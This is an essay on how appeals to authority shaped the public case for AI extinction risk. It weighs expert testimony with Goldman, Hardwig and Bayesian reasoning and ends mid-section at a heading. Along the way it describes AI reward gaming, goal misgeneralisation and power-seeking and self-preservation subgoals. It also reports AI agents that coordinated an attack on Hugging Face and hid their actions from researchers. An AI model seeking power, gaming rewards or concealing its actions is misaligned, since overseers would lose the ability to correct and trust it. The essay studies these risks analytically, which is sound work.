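# Arguments from Authority in the Public Case for AI Risk, and What They Did to the Field's Credibility

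## The claim that AI could end humanity, the argument for it, and the people who vouch for it

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that artificial intelligence kills all humans or permanently takes away their control of the future. The worry usually concerns superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at almost all intellectual tasks, and alignment, getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. The AI safety field consists of the researchers, institutes and campaigners who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised the possibility of existential risk before the field existed, but since about 2014 the public has often heard about it from well-known people who believe the risk is real.

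Suppose a woman hears on the news that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI drives humanity extinct within a few decades. Such a figure is called a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Hinton repeated it in a Guardian interview in October 2026, according to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜. The woman now knows that a highly qualified man is worried, but she doesn't know why, so she could check only his credibility.

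Her brother hears the reasons Hinton gave to the *Atlantic*, as summarised in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). Someone tells an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide to make the world better for themselves, and would probably leave them alone. But a system with almost any task also has a reason to keep itself running, and may take control from humans to get things done. Hinton calls self-preservation and control subgoals. Because the brother has been given reasons, he can dispute them, and may well end up less worried than his sister. He can ask why a system clever enough to understand the request would take control that nobody offered, and whether someone could switch it off.

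The sister received an argument from authority, which supports a claim by who holds it rather than by the reasons for it. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objects to such arguments. He called extinction predictions irresponsible and unscientific in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, in *我爱辛顿，但我恨他的预测* (2026), reported his complaint that Hinton's number is one famous scientist's intuition, and that presenting it as authoritative distorts public understanding. Hinton replied, as 字母榜 recounts, that he wasn't predicting anything. He wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, and said nobody would get into a car with a 10 percent chance of rolling over. That reply concedes much of Huang's objection, because a number meant to convey seriousness gets most of its force from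 the person who chose it. But anyone who stops worrying because the head of Nvidia tells them to is also deferring to authority.

### The argument in five steps

The philosopher Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, wrote what is probably the most careful version of the technical argument. Slightly simplified, it goes like this:

1. AI systems become highly capable. They outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion.
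2. They pursue goals. They make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what power would do for those plans. Companies have strong incentives to build such systems because they are useful.
3. Some of their goals differ from what people intended.
4. These systems seek power, since money, computing resources and influence help with nearly any goal.
5. Humans lose control, and can't get it back.

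The third step depends on how developers make these systems, which is by rewarding behaviour they can measure. They neither choose nor directly see the goal that results. Sometimes the reward is a poor stand-in for what they wanted. One simulated agent, rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Even when the reward is fine, the system can learn the wrong goal from it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

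The fifth step separates this worry from ordinary fears about dangerous machinery, because a capable system with the wrong goals would work against the people who wanted to correct it. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination, by contrast, isn't trying to spread, even though it is hard to clean up.

Carlsmith also put numbers on the argument. He split it into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, with 2070 as the deadline: 65 percent that powerful planning systems become feasible, 80 percent that there are strong incentives to build them, 40 percent that safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive, 65 percent that some of the unsafe ones seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage, 40 percent that this grows into the disempowerment of nearly everyone, and 95 percent that such an outcome is an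 existential catastrophe. Multiplied together:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

A year later he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He calls the numbers unstable and subjective. Changing only the two 40 percent estimates to 80 percent gives an answer of about 21 percent, and changing them to 10 percent gives about 0.3 percent, so two people who accept the whole structure can still differ by a factor of 64.

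### Would such systems really seek power?

Philosophers have attacked the fourth step hardest. It rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that certain intermediate goals, such as power, are useful for many different final goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that the rest follows. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument depends on the much stronger claim that AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

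A natural reply is that Thorstad has scruples and a badly trained AI might not. Thorstad wants a reason to expect such an extreme failure, because an AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is also misaligned but endangers no one. He adds that language models now understand morality rather well. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine itself as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave the right reasons.

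That last piece of evidence seems weak. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical is little evidence of what an agent does in the middle of a task, and a system can understand what people value without sharing those values. Carlsmith gives the example of a chess program built to lose. Making it more intelligent won't lead it to see that it ought to win, even after it has learned what humans mean by "ought". In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents mounted a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their task was to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and Ma quotes Hinton as saying that they worked together and hid what they were doing from the researchers. This is a very long way from seizing the world, so Thorstad can still reasonably demand an argument that AI would seek power to a catastrophic degree, but the attack makes his confidence that moral understanding will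 carry over into conduct seem less justified.

Some researchers have tried to settle the question with mathematics. In a 2021 theorem, Alexander Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to reach valuable states in the future. They take an agent that values various outcomes, shuffle which outcome gets which value, and count the results. Most of the resulting agents favour staying switched on, roughly because shutdown is a single state and staying on leaves many others open. Thorstad answers that we learn little about the agent developers train by counting possible agents. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and that isn't a matter of luck, even though shuffling his values would produce many possible Thorstads who would rob, blackmail or murder her.

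This is a good reply if training instils values about as reliably as a decent upbringing does. But the third step of the argument is that it doesn't, so much of the disagreement about power is about training. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes the middle position that the convergence thesis is partly true but may predict little until we know an agent's goals.

People who worry about AI have also published objections to the argument. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists many gaps in the argument, with the caveat that a gap may well be fillable. The group's list of ten arguments for the same conclusion includes one in which AI doesn't seek power but helps people develop other catastrophic technologies.

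### Why listeners look to people instead

A layperson can follow the five steps but would struggle to check them. The first is a forecast about technology, the third depends on details of machine learning that specialists dispute, and all five concern systems more capable than any people can examine today. Someone without time to study these questions will reasonably ask what the experts think.

Many experts haven't checked the steps either. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, and 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. (Field reports in the abstract that just 21 percent had heard of it, which is inconsistent with the 63 percent, but on either figure most respondents didn't know the idea.) Respondents also split on the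 second and fourth steps. Thirty-seven percent agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 51 percent expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge in sufficiently advanced systems.

Yet 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 40 percent of the sample endorsed the concern while barely knowing one of the main ideas behind it. They may have had other catastrophes in mind, such as misuse, or they may have been deferring to colleagues. The percentages are rough, since only about a tenth of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied. He also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about safety concepts, and concludes that the field should explain them better. It is equally possible that people who were already worried chose to read about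 them.

The technical argument itself relies partly on deference to experts. Carlsmith says he based his 65 percent estimate for the first premise partly on expert opinion, and he warns that the people he talks to most about these issues are heavily selected for being concerned about them. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes "Expert opinion" as its tenth argument, which is that the typical member of several relevant groups often puts the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment between 0.4 and 5 percent. The objection it lists is that none of these groups has shown any skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. It also names people who have favourably discussed eight of the other nine arguments.

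Authority in this debate comes in five kinds:

- Fame in another field. The physicist Stephen Hawking voiced the worry in 2014.
- Technical standing. Hinton's own research helped to make modern AI possible.
- Inside knowledge. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic, a frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable AI models, like OpenAI or Google DeepMind), and warned that AI could kill all humans within ten years, as The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) reported.
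- A count of expert opinions. In the largest survey of AI researchers, by Field's summary, roughly 40 percent saw more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes.
- An official body. Over 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, among them nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations.

These five overlap a good deal. Hinton's Nobel Prize is a technical credential, but many listeners probably respond to it simply as fame, and he is also a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*. Anyone who adds up the five as if they were separate will count some people twice.

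Someone who heard only that 100 experts had written an international report on AI safety, with a chapter on losing control, would likely expect much more definite claims than the official report makes. Bengio and colleagues write that for humans to lose control, AI systems would need sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and deployment in places that give them the opportunity. They write that expert opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly", and that there is too little evidence to determine whether today's systems would scale up to this danger. In February 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, they judged that AI agents could not yet operate on their own for long enough to cause a loss of control.

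### Credibility with whom

Credibility is the degree to which an audience expects what a person or field says to be true. It can vary from one audience to another, and the AI safety field has three audiences that matter here.

The public mostly has to judge the people making the argument, while other researchers can check at least some of its steps. These researchers also have professional reasons to care if a claim goes beyond its evidence. They include the machine-learning specialists Field surveyed and the AI ethics community, which is concerned mainly with present harms such as bias, surveillance and labour exploitation.

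Governments have staff who can examine an argument, but they also have to decide whom to invite. Hinton briefed US senators behind closed doors in September 2026 and told reporters afterwards that Congress might have one year left to impose safety measures. The following month he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He says in Ma's article that the senators responded to his comparison between regulating AI and the way the Food and Drug Administration checks that medicines are safe. So they were persuaded partly by a reason, although a less famous man with the same comparison might never have been invited. Thorstad thinks governments have already done more than the arguments justify. He cites the summit that the British prime minister Rishi Sunak convened in 2023 and SB 1047, a bill aimed largely at existential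 risk that California's legislature passed in 2024, and he argues that concern on this scale needs a correspondingly strong argument.

This leaves open how much of the public case for AI risk has rested on authority, since the people with the credentials often gave reasons as well. It also leaves open whether relying on authority damaged the field's credibility, and if so, with which audience. Huang's complaint and the senators' invitation suggest different answers to this second question.

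## When an expert's word is good evidence

The woman who heard Hinton's number on the news couldn't check it, but that doesn't make it foolish of her to take it seriously. The philosopher Hardwig begins *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) with a list of things he believes without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburetor needs rebuilding. He could look into any one of these, but life is too short to look into them all, and he suspects he lacks the mathematical ability to check some of his other beliefs, such as relativity.

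Hardwig defends beliefs held on an expert's word by arguing that a person can have good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons. A patient who can't read scans may still know that her doctor spent years learning to read them. If she insisted on judging her scan herself, her opinion would be cruder, and Hardwig concludes that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational. Researchers defer to each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

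The defence has conditions that are hard to meet in the case of AI risk. A chain of deference has to end with somebody who has the evidence. Some respondents in Field's survey endorsed concern but barely knew what instrumental convergence was, and they may only have been repeating what colleagues had told them. Hardwig also admits that when even the best experts disagree, a layperson must either suspend judgement or choose on some basis that isn't rational.

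The economist Scott Sumner treated disagreement about AI as a reason for concern in a March 2017 post on Econlib, an economics site. He had noticed that journalists could make a long list of very smart people who feared AI and another of very smart people who didn't. In economics, he wrote, a split like that means nobody knows enough to say who is right, and if the same is true of a threat to human existence, he is very worried. That seems a good argument that the risk isn't negligible, though it doesn't help anyone decide between 1 percent and 50. It also depends on both lists containing people who know something about the question. Sumner named Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the worried experts, and one reader replied that none of the four had worked extensively on AI.

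### Goldman's five tests

So a listener needs some way to tell better experts from worse ones without becoming an expert. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to choose between two experts who contradict each other:

1. the arguments they give for their own views and against each other's
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what qualified judges think of them, including their degrees and prizes
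4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

Listening to experts' arguments helps outsiders decide whom to trust less than one would hope. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only specialists can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if outsiders can tell too. A fair amount of the case for AI risk is exoteric. For example, anyone can judge whether companies have an incentive to build systems that make and carry out plans. But whether training will give those systems goals that nobody intended is esoteric, and most of the case depends on it. A novice can still watch how the experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more, even if the novice can't judge the answers. Goldman warns, however, that quick and smooth replies may only show skill at debating, and experts who often discuss extinction on podcasts get a lot of practice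 at that.

Credentials don't settle the dispute over AI risk. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for closely related work. Hinton and Bengio warn of catastrophe, while LeCun thinks such fears are badly overblown. The award is a reason to take all three more seriously than someone with no expertise, but it isn't a reason to believe one of them over the others.

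Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get, because claims that only experts can assess sometimes become checkable by anyone later. An ordinary person today can only guess whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can check by looking up. Someone who keeps getting such questions right evidently knows something, especially if the questions had thousands of possible answers. Listeners can apply this test to AI experts' past predictions about the technology, but hardly to their predictions of extinction.

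Agreement and interests are also easy to observe, but it is much harder to know what to conclude from them.

### What a second opinion adds

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how far an expert's word should move a listener. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that 60 percent of experts would warn of a catastrophe if one were coming, and 20 percent would warn if it weren't. A warning from an expert picked at random then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the listener's odds to 3 to 19, or about 14 percent.

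If three experts give the same warning and each reached it independently, the listener multiplies the odds by 3 for each expert. The odds become 27 to 19, a probability of about 59 percent. But if all three rely on the same argument, the second and third warnings add no evidence and the probability stays at about 14 percent, because a mistake in that argument would have misled all three.

Goldman proves a general version of this. The weight of the second expert's agreement depends on how much more likely she is to agree with the first when he is right than when he is wrong. A blind follower agrees in both cases, so her likelihood ratio is 1 and she adds nothing. The same is true of someone who would agree with him 80 percent of the time whether or not he is right. If she would agree 90 percent of the time when he is right and 60 percent when he is wrong, the ratio is 1.5, and her agreement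 raises the listener's confidence from 14 percent to about 19.

According to Goldman, a second expert is independent enough to count if she has evidence of her own, or if she has checked the first expert's reasons for flaws he hadn't considered and found that the reasons held up. The second condition matters more for AI risk, since nobody can run a separate experiment on human extinction. A researcher who spent a month trying and failing to refute Carlsmith's six premises would add something, but outsiders can't distinguish her from one who agreed after skimming the summary and would add almost nothing.

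People seem to be bad at telling a true consensus from a false one. In four experiments reported in *The Illusion of Consensus* (*Psychological Science*), participants were equally confident in a conclusion whether the agreement behind it came from independent primary sources or was a false consensus.

For larger groups there is a handy formula. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n experts give equally accurate estimates and the errors of any two of them have the same correlation r. Together they are worth

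n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent experts. This follows from the variance of an average: individual mistakes cancel out as the group grows, and shared mistakes don't. With 1,000 signers and r = 0.3, the formula gives 1,000 / 300.7, or about 3.3. The first ten signers are already worth 2.7, so the other 990 add about 0.6 between them. Even a million signers would never be worth more than 1/r, which is 3.33. The result was surprising enough that *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) set out to supply the intuition behind it.

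The 0.3 is only an assumption. With r = 0.1, the thousand signers would be worth about ten independent experts. Agreement alone doesn't make r high, because r measures how far experts make the same mistakes, and people also agree when they are all right. Still, open letters look like a clear case of correlated opinion, since the signers have often read the same few arguments and many know each other.

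### How many people were asked

A list of signers also leaves out everyone who declined to sign, and their refusals are evidence too. With the same figures as before, 60 percent of experts would warn if the danger were real and 20 percent would if it weren't. That means 40 percent would decline if the danger were real and 80 percent would if it weren't, so each refusal halves the odds that the danger is real.

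Suppose a letter has 1,000 signatures, and that about 60 percent of the experts asked would sign if the danger were real and 20 percent if it weren't. The signatures are evidence for the danger if the organisers asked about 1,700 experts, but evidence against it if they asked 5,000. The break-even point is roughly 2,600. Someone who sees only the names can't tell how many experts were asked, and organisers who ask enough people will collect 1,000 names whether or not the danger is real.

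These numbers treat a refusal as stronger evidence than it is, because some people don't sign for other reasons: they dislike one sentence, they never sign letters, or the email went to spam. This moves the likelihood ratio of a refusal closer to 1, and that of a signature too if signing depends partly on who happened to open the email. Researchers who survey experts can at least report how many people they invited, though most of the people Field emailed never answered.

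### Whose opinion is it?

Experts could make this counting easier by saying which of their opinions are their own. People who discuss AI risk online distinguish between an independent impression, which is what someone would believe from their own reasoning before adjusting for what others think, and an all-things-considered belief, which is what they believe after adjusting. The EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces the idea to a blog comment by Rolf Nelson, who lamented that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they factored in everyone else's.

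Someone who has to act should normally use their all-things-considered belief, since other people's opinions are evidence. But when people report these beliefs to each other, the same reasoning can be counted more than once. Suppose Anna's own reasoning gives her a p(doom) of 20 percent and Ben's gives him 2 percent. Ben respects Anna, so he moves halfway toward her figure and announces 11 percent. A journalist who averages the two announced figures gets 15.5 percent, although the average of their independent impressions is 11. The journalist has unintentionally given Anna's reasoning three-quarters of the weight. If a third person then defers to that average, her reasoning is counted again.

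*EA Concepts* recommends that people share their initial impressions in group discussions, even if they no longer quite believe them, so that everyone learns as much as possible from each person's private experience. The forecaster who wrote *Broad timelines* says he usually states probabilities closer to those he would give without deferring to others, to avoid what he calls deference cascades. But he adds that he can't fully separate the two, because his views come from talking to a wide range of people. Robin Hanson, an economist, raised a similar difficulty in 2009 when he asked whether a fact someone looked up in an encyclopedia is their own impression or a belief they took from others.

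The distinction between an expert's own judgment and deference to other experts is blurry. Carlsmith, for example, is unusually open about relying partly on expert opinion, so an expert who defers to him is partly deferring back to other experts. Even a rough version of the distinction would improve the public debate, because a p(doom) on the news is almost never labeled as one or the other.

### When the listener knows the argument

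Hinton's critics and admirers both discuss his credentials at length. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued in 2007 that "argument screens off authority," meaning that credentials stop mattering once a listener has fully understood and assessed the argument.

The term comes from probability theory, and Yudkowsky explains it with the example of a sprinkler that runs for part of the night and makes the pavement slippery. If all you know is that it's night, there is a 9 percent chance that the pavement is slippery. If you know the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90 percent, and learning that it's night doesn't change it, because night only mattered by making the sprinkler more likely to be on.

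Expert opinion works similarly, at least ideally. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and these arguments convince experts. A listener who knows only that an expert is convinced can infer that there is probably a good argument somewhere. Once she has the argument itself, she no longer needs the inference. In symbols:

P(claim | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim | argument)

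This is why the brother who heard Hinton's reasons could sensibly end up less worried than his sister. Say both of them started at 5 percent and rose to 14 on hearing that Hinton was worried. The brother then examines the whole argument and gives it a likelihood ratio of 2. He should replace the 3 he had already given Hinton with this 2, and come down to about 10 percent, because the 3 assumed that Hinton had a better argument. Multiplying the two ratios would take him to 24 percent, but it would count the same argument twice.

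But this only works if the brother can assess the argument. Yudkowsky acknowledges that an argument is just impressive noises to a listener without the technical knowledge. He also grants that an expert's opinion still has some value even to a fairly competent listener, because a good expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and judging a single step may take intuitions built up over thirty years. Yudkowsky would trust the physicist E. T. Jaynes slightly more than himself on the same statement about probability, although he has a small correction to one of Jaynes's books.

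Almost everyone who hears the case for AI risk can assess only part of it. The brother can judge about as well as Hinton whether someone could switch off a dangerous system, since Hinton has no special training in institutions or security. He can't judge what a neural network learns from its rewards, so Hinton's half-century of work on neural networks should still count on that step. A sensible listener would therefore decide how much to trust the speaker at each step, instead of deciding once for the whole argument. This takes more effort than simply believing Hinton or ignoring him, and a listener who overrates his own understanding will stop deferring too early.

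### Experts outside their field

If expertise counts step by step, it matters where it ends. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) calls people epistemic trespassers when they are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they aren't. His main example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and the common cold. When researchers tested this and found no effect, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science, while vitamin tablet makers paid for his campaign.

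Hawking's comments on AI may belong in the same category, but Ballantyne's more interesting point concerns "hybridized questions", which need evidence or skills from more than one field. Finding out what killed the dinosaurs, for example, takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. AI risk is at least as mixed. How soon machines will outperform people is a forecasting problem. What goals they will learn is a question about machine learning, whether goals lead to power-seeking is partly philosophy, and whether governments and companies could stop a misbehaving system depends on politics and computer security. Nobody is an expert in all of these, so anyone who states a confident p(doom) is trespassing in at least one field. That includes Hinton and the philosophers, as well as Huang when he dismisses the risk.

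Ballantyne considers three excuses a trespasser might offer, and thinks they rarely work: the other field has nothing relevant to add, his own evidence already settles the matter, or his skills carry over. The third is probably the most common, since clever people tend to assume they can think clearly about anything. Psychologists have found that skills often fail to carry over even between similar tasks, and that people apply old skills where they don't belong. In one study, researchers put a trick question among ordinary mathematics problems: "There are 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship ..." About three-quarters of the students gave a number. An engineer who treats loss of control as one more bug to fix may be making this kind of mistake, and so may a philosopher who reasons about a trained network as if it were a textbook's perfectly rational agent.

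Some writers have pushed back. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have the needed skills and evidence more often than philosophers recognise, but must also have a good sense of how and to whom to defer. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, reads Ballantyne as telling people to stay in their lane, and asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. That reading is a bit unfair to Ballantyne, who suspects that people must trespass to answer most important questions, and suggests that they do it together with experts from the other fields.

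The weight of expert opinion on AI risk depends heavily on who counts as an expert. If the experts are machine-learning researchers, many of the people who have studied the risk longest are outsiders. If they are members of the AI safety field, most of them joined because they were already worried, so their agreement is weak evidence.

One practical way for experts to stay within their expertise is to make conditional claims. A machine-learning researcher does this if she says that agents trained in a certain way often learn goals nobody intended, and that *if* such agents also became powerful and hard to stop, the result could be a disaster. She can leave others to judge whether that condition will be met, though headlines usually omit the condition.

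### Interests, and testimony against them

An expert with a reason to lie deserves less trust, and Goldman notes that interests can also distort sincere opinions. He cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies.

Listeners can often find out who pays an expert, so checking for conflicts of interest is among the more usable of Goldman's tests. In AI risk, it tends to raise doubts about experts on both sides. Nvidia sells the chips, so Huang benefits if people aren't worried about AI. Safety researchers depend on funders who think the danger is serious, and their jobs would be harder to justify if it weren't. Goldman worries most about biases that a whole field shares, for instance when researchers exaggerate the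 strength of their evidence to attract money. An outsider will have trouble spotting these, because every expert she consults may have the same bias.

Sumner applied this test without naming it. When his readers pointed out that people who worked in AI weren't worried, he answered that he would expect this "even if there were hidden dangers", which gives their calm a likelihood ratio of about 1. That is fair, but a sceptic could say the same about someone who has built a career on studying catastrophes and reports that one is coming.

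An expert's statement is more informative when it is the opposite of what we expect, such as a warning from a chip executive or reassurance from a campaigner against AI risk. Suppose the executive would warn the public with a probability of 30 percent if the danger were real and 10 percent if it weren't, and would otherwise reassure them. If a listener thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the danger is real, the executive's reassurance should lower that estimate to about 4 percent, while a warning should raise it to about 14. Suppose the campaigner would warn with a probability of 90 percent if the danger were real and 70 percent if it weren't. Her warning should raise the same listener's estimate from 5 percent to about 6, but if she announced that she had changed her mind and the danger was small, it should fall below 2 percent.

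There is a case for giving extra weight to testimony that goes against the speaker's interests. American rules of evidence admit certain second-hand statements on similar grounds, if they were so contrary to the speaker's interests that a reasonable person would have made them only if he believed them true. By this standard, the objections AI Impacts published to the basic case for AI risk deserve more attention than the same objections from a company that sells AI.

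Testimony against interest is good evidence that the speaker is sincere, but sincere experts can be wrong, and Pauling may well have been one of them. It can also be hard to tell whether a warning goes against the speaker's interest. When the head of a frontier lab warns that his product could end humanity, he appears to be hurting his own business, but he may also be telling investors how powerful the product is, or inviting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. An employee who resigns in protest gives up a salary but may gain an audience. A listener who can't tell whether the speaker lost anything by giving a warning should treat it as ordinary testimony.

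### Is anyone an expert on a catastrophe that has never happened?

The discussion so far has assumed that there are experts on AI risk to choose between. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi doubts that experts deserve special trust on uncertain questions. He reads the empirical evidence as showing that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, and are subject to much the same biases. Hardwig's view of expertise offers a partial answer. He thinks that an expert is someone who has carried out long and systematic inquiry, and that her opinion is better than a layperson's whenever such inquiry is needed to settle the question and can settle it.

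The lack of a precedent doesn't by itself prevent inquiry from settling whether AI will destroy humanity. One of Sumner's readers brought up the Manhattan Project physicists, who had to work out before the first atomic test whether the explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the air or the sea. Nobody had ever seen this happen, but the physicists were clearly experts on it because they could calculate from a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions. AI researchers have no theory like that for what a superintelligence would do. They do have experiments on smaller systems, such as the agent that ran to where the coin used to be, but they disagree about how far these results carry over to much more capable systems.

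Track records won't show which forecasters of extinction to trust. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 10 percent and another puts it at 1 percent. Extinction would leave no one to check the forecasts, and survival would barely help to choose between them, because both forecasters considered it likely. The likelihood ratio would be 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1, so someone who had trusted them equally should then favour the second by about 52 to 48.

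Goldman distinguishes experts in a strong sense, who know many true answers to the main questions of a field, from experts in a weaker sense, who may know only the evidence, the arguments and what prominent researchers make of them. It seems that nobody can currently show that they are an expert in the strong sense on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe. There are experts in the weak sense, many of whom work in AI safety. Most of the machine-learning specialists in Field's survey would not qualify, because they had barely heard of instrumental convergence, but many of them are presumably experts in the strong sense on narrower questions, such as what current training methods do to a model.

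A listener can learn a good deal from experts if she asks each of them about what they know. A machine-learning researcher can tell her how often trained systems pick up unintended goals, and a safety researcher can tell her which objections to the argument have answers. Either will also give her a probability that humanity ends if she asks, but no one has yet shown any skill at estimating this probability.

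## Famous names and open letters, 2014 to 2025

For years the fear that machines might wipe out humanity had few famous backers. In the 1990s the philosopher Nick Bostrom joined an online discussion group run by the Extropy Institute, a Californian organisation whose members hoped that technology, including superintelligence, would abolish disease and death. Khatchadourian's *The Doomsday Invention* (2015) credits him with bringing order to ideas that might otherwise never have spread beyond that part of the internet. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander sums up the reaction he remembers from around 2007 as "come back when anyone believes this besides random Internet crackpots".

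That is a demand for better witnesses, and by early 2015 the idea had three of the best-known people alive.

### What Musk, Hawking and Gates said

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in mid-2014 and became a *New York Times* best-seller. His central worry is that an AI could improve itself and soon far exceed the human brain. People might then be to the AI what gorillas, now close to extinction, are to people. The book makes a long, dense argument, but many people heard of it only because somebody famous had recommended it.

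One of them was Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who recommended it on Twitter in August 2014 and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October, answering an audience question at MIT, he guessed that AI was humanity's "biggest existential threat", called for some regulatory oversight, and said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) prints the full answer, in which his only reason is a comparison with stories where a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, but can't. The comparison illustrates overconfidence but gives no reason to think that AI is like a demon. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* openly explained why the remark was news. Its subheading said that when such a prominent pioneer worries, "the world listens".

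Hawking gave better reasons. In May 2014 he published an article in The Independent with the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that a machine with superhuman intelligence could keep improving its own design. They warned that such a machine might out-manipulate human leaders and develop weapons nobody understands. They thought people would prepare if aliens sent a message that they would arrive in a few decades, yet almost nobody was preparing for AI. These points support the first of the five steps in the technical argument, that AI becomes highly capable. Their only comment on goals and power-seeking was that the long-term impact depends on whether anyone can control AI at all. The headline named Hawking, although Russell, who co-wrote the standard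 textbook on AI, knew the most about the subject.

Far more people probably remember Hawking's answer that December when the BBC asked about his upgraded speech software. He said full AI "could spell the end of the human race" because it would redesign itself ever faster, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time".

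Gates said the least. In a Reddit question-and-answer session in January 2015, reported in Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, he wrote that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well. A few decades later, he wrote, they would be intelligent enough to be a concern, but he gave no reason for that concern. He said he agreed with Musk and didn't understand why some people weren't concerned.

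Musk, Gates and Hawking had apparently drawn on the same small group of writers, so their opinions were not independent. Musk had read Bostrom, and Gates agreed with Musk and recommended Bostrom's book too. Hawking's article came out before the book, but it named Bostrom's institute among the few places that took the problem seriously. It also named the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark had just co-founded to work on large risks from technology.

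Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute used famous endorsers to advertise the book. It quoted a line from Gates and Musk's tweet, leaving out his sentence about nukes. It also quoted Nils Nilsson, the only one of the three who had spent his career in AI. But Brundage complained in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* that, despite all the attention, mischaracterisations of Bostrom and his endorsers abounded. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that works on AI risk, had tried to correct two of them in December 2014, in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, published by the World Economic Forum. He explained that the case for worrying doesn't assume that human-level AI is coming soon, or that an AI will "wake up" and turn malicious. The fear is that it destroys humanity as a side effect of using every available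 resource for its goals. He conceded that these points alone don't establish a serious existential threat.

### "None of them are AI researchers"

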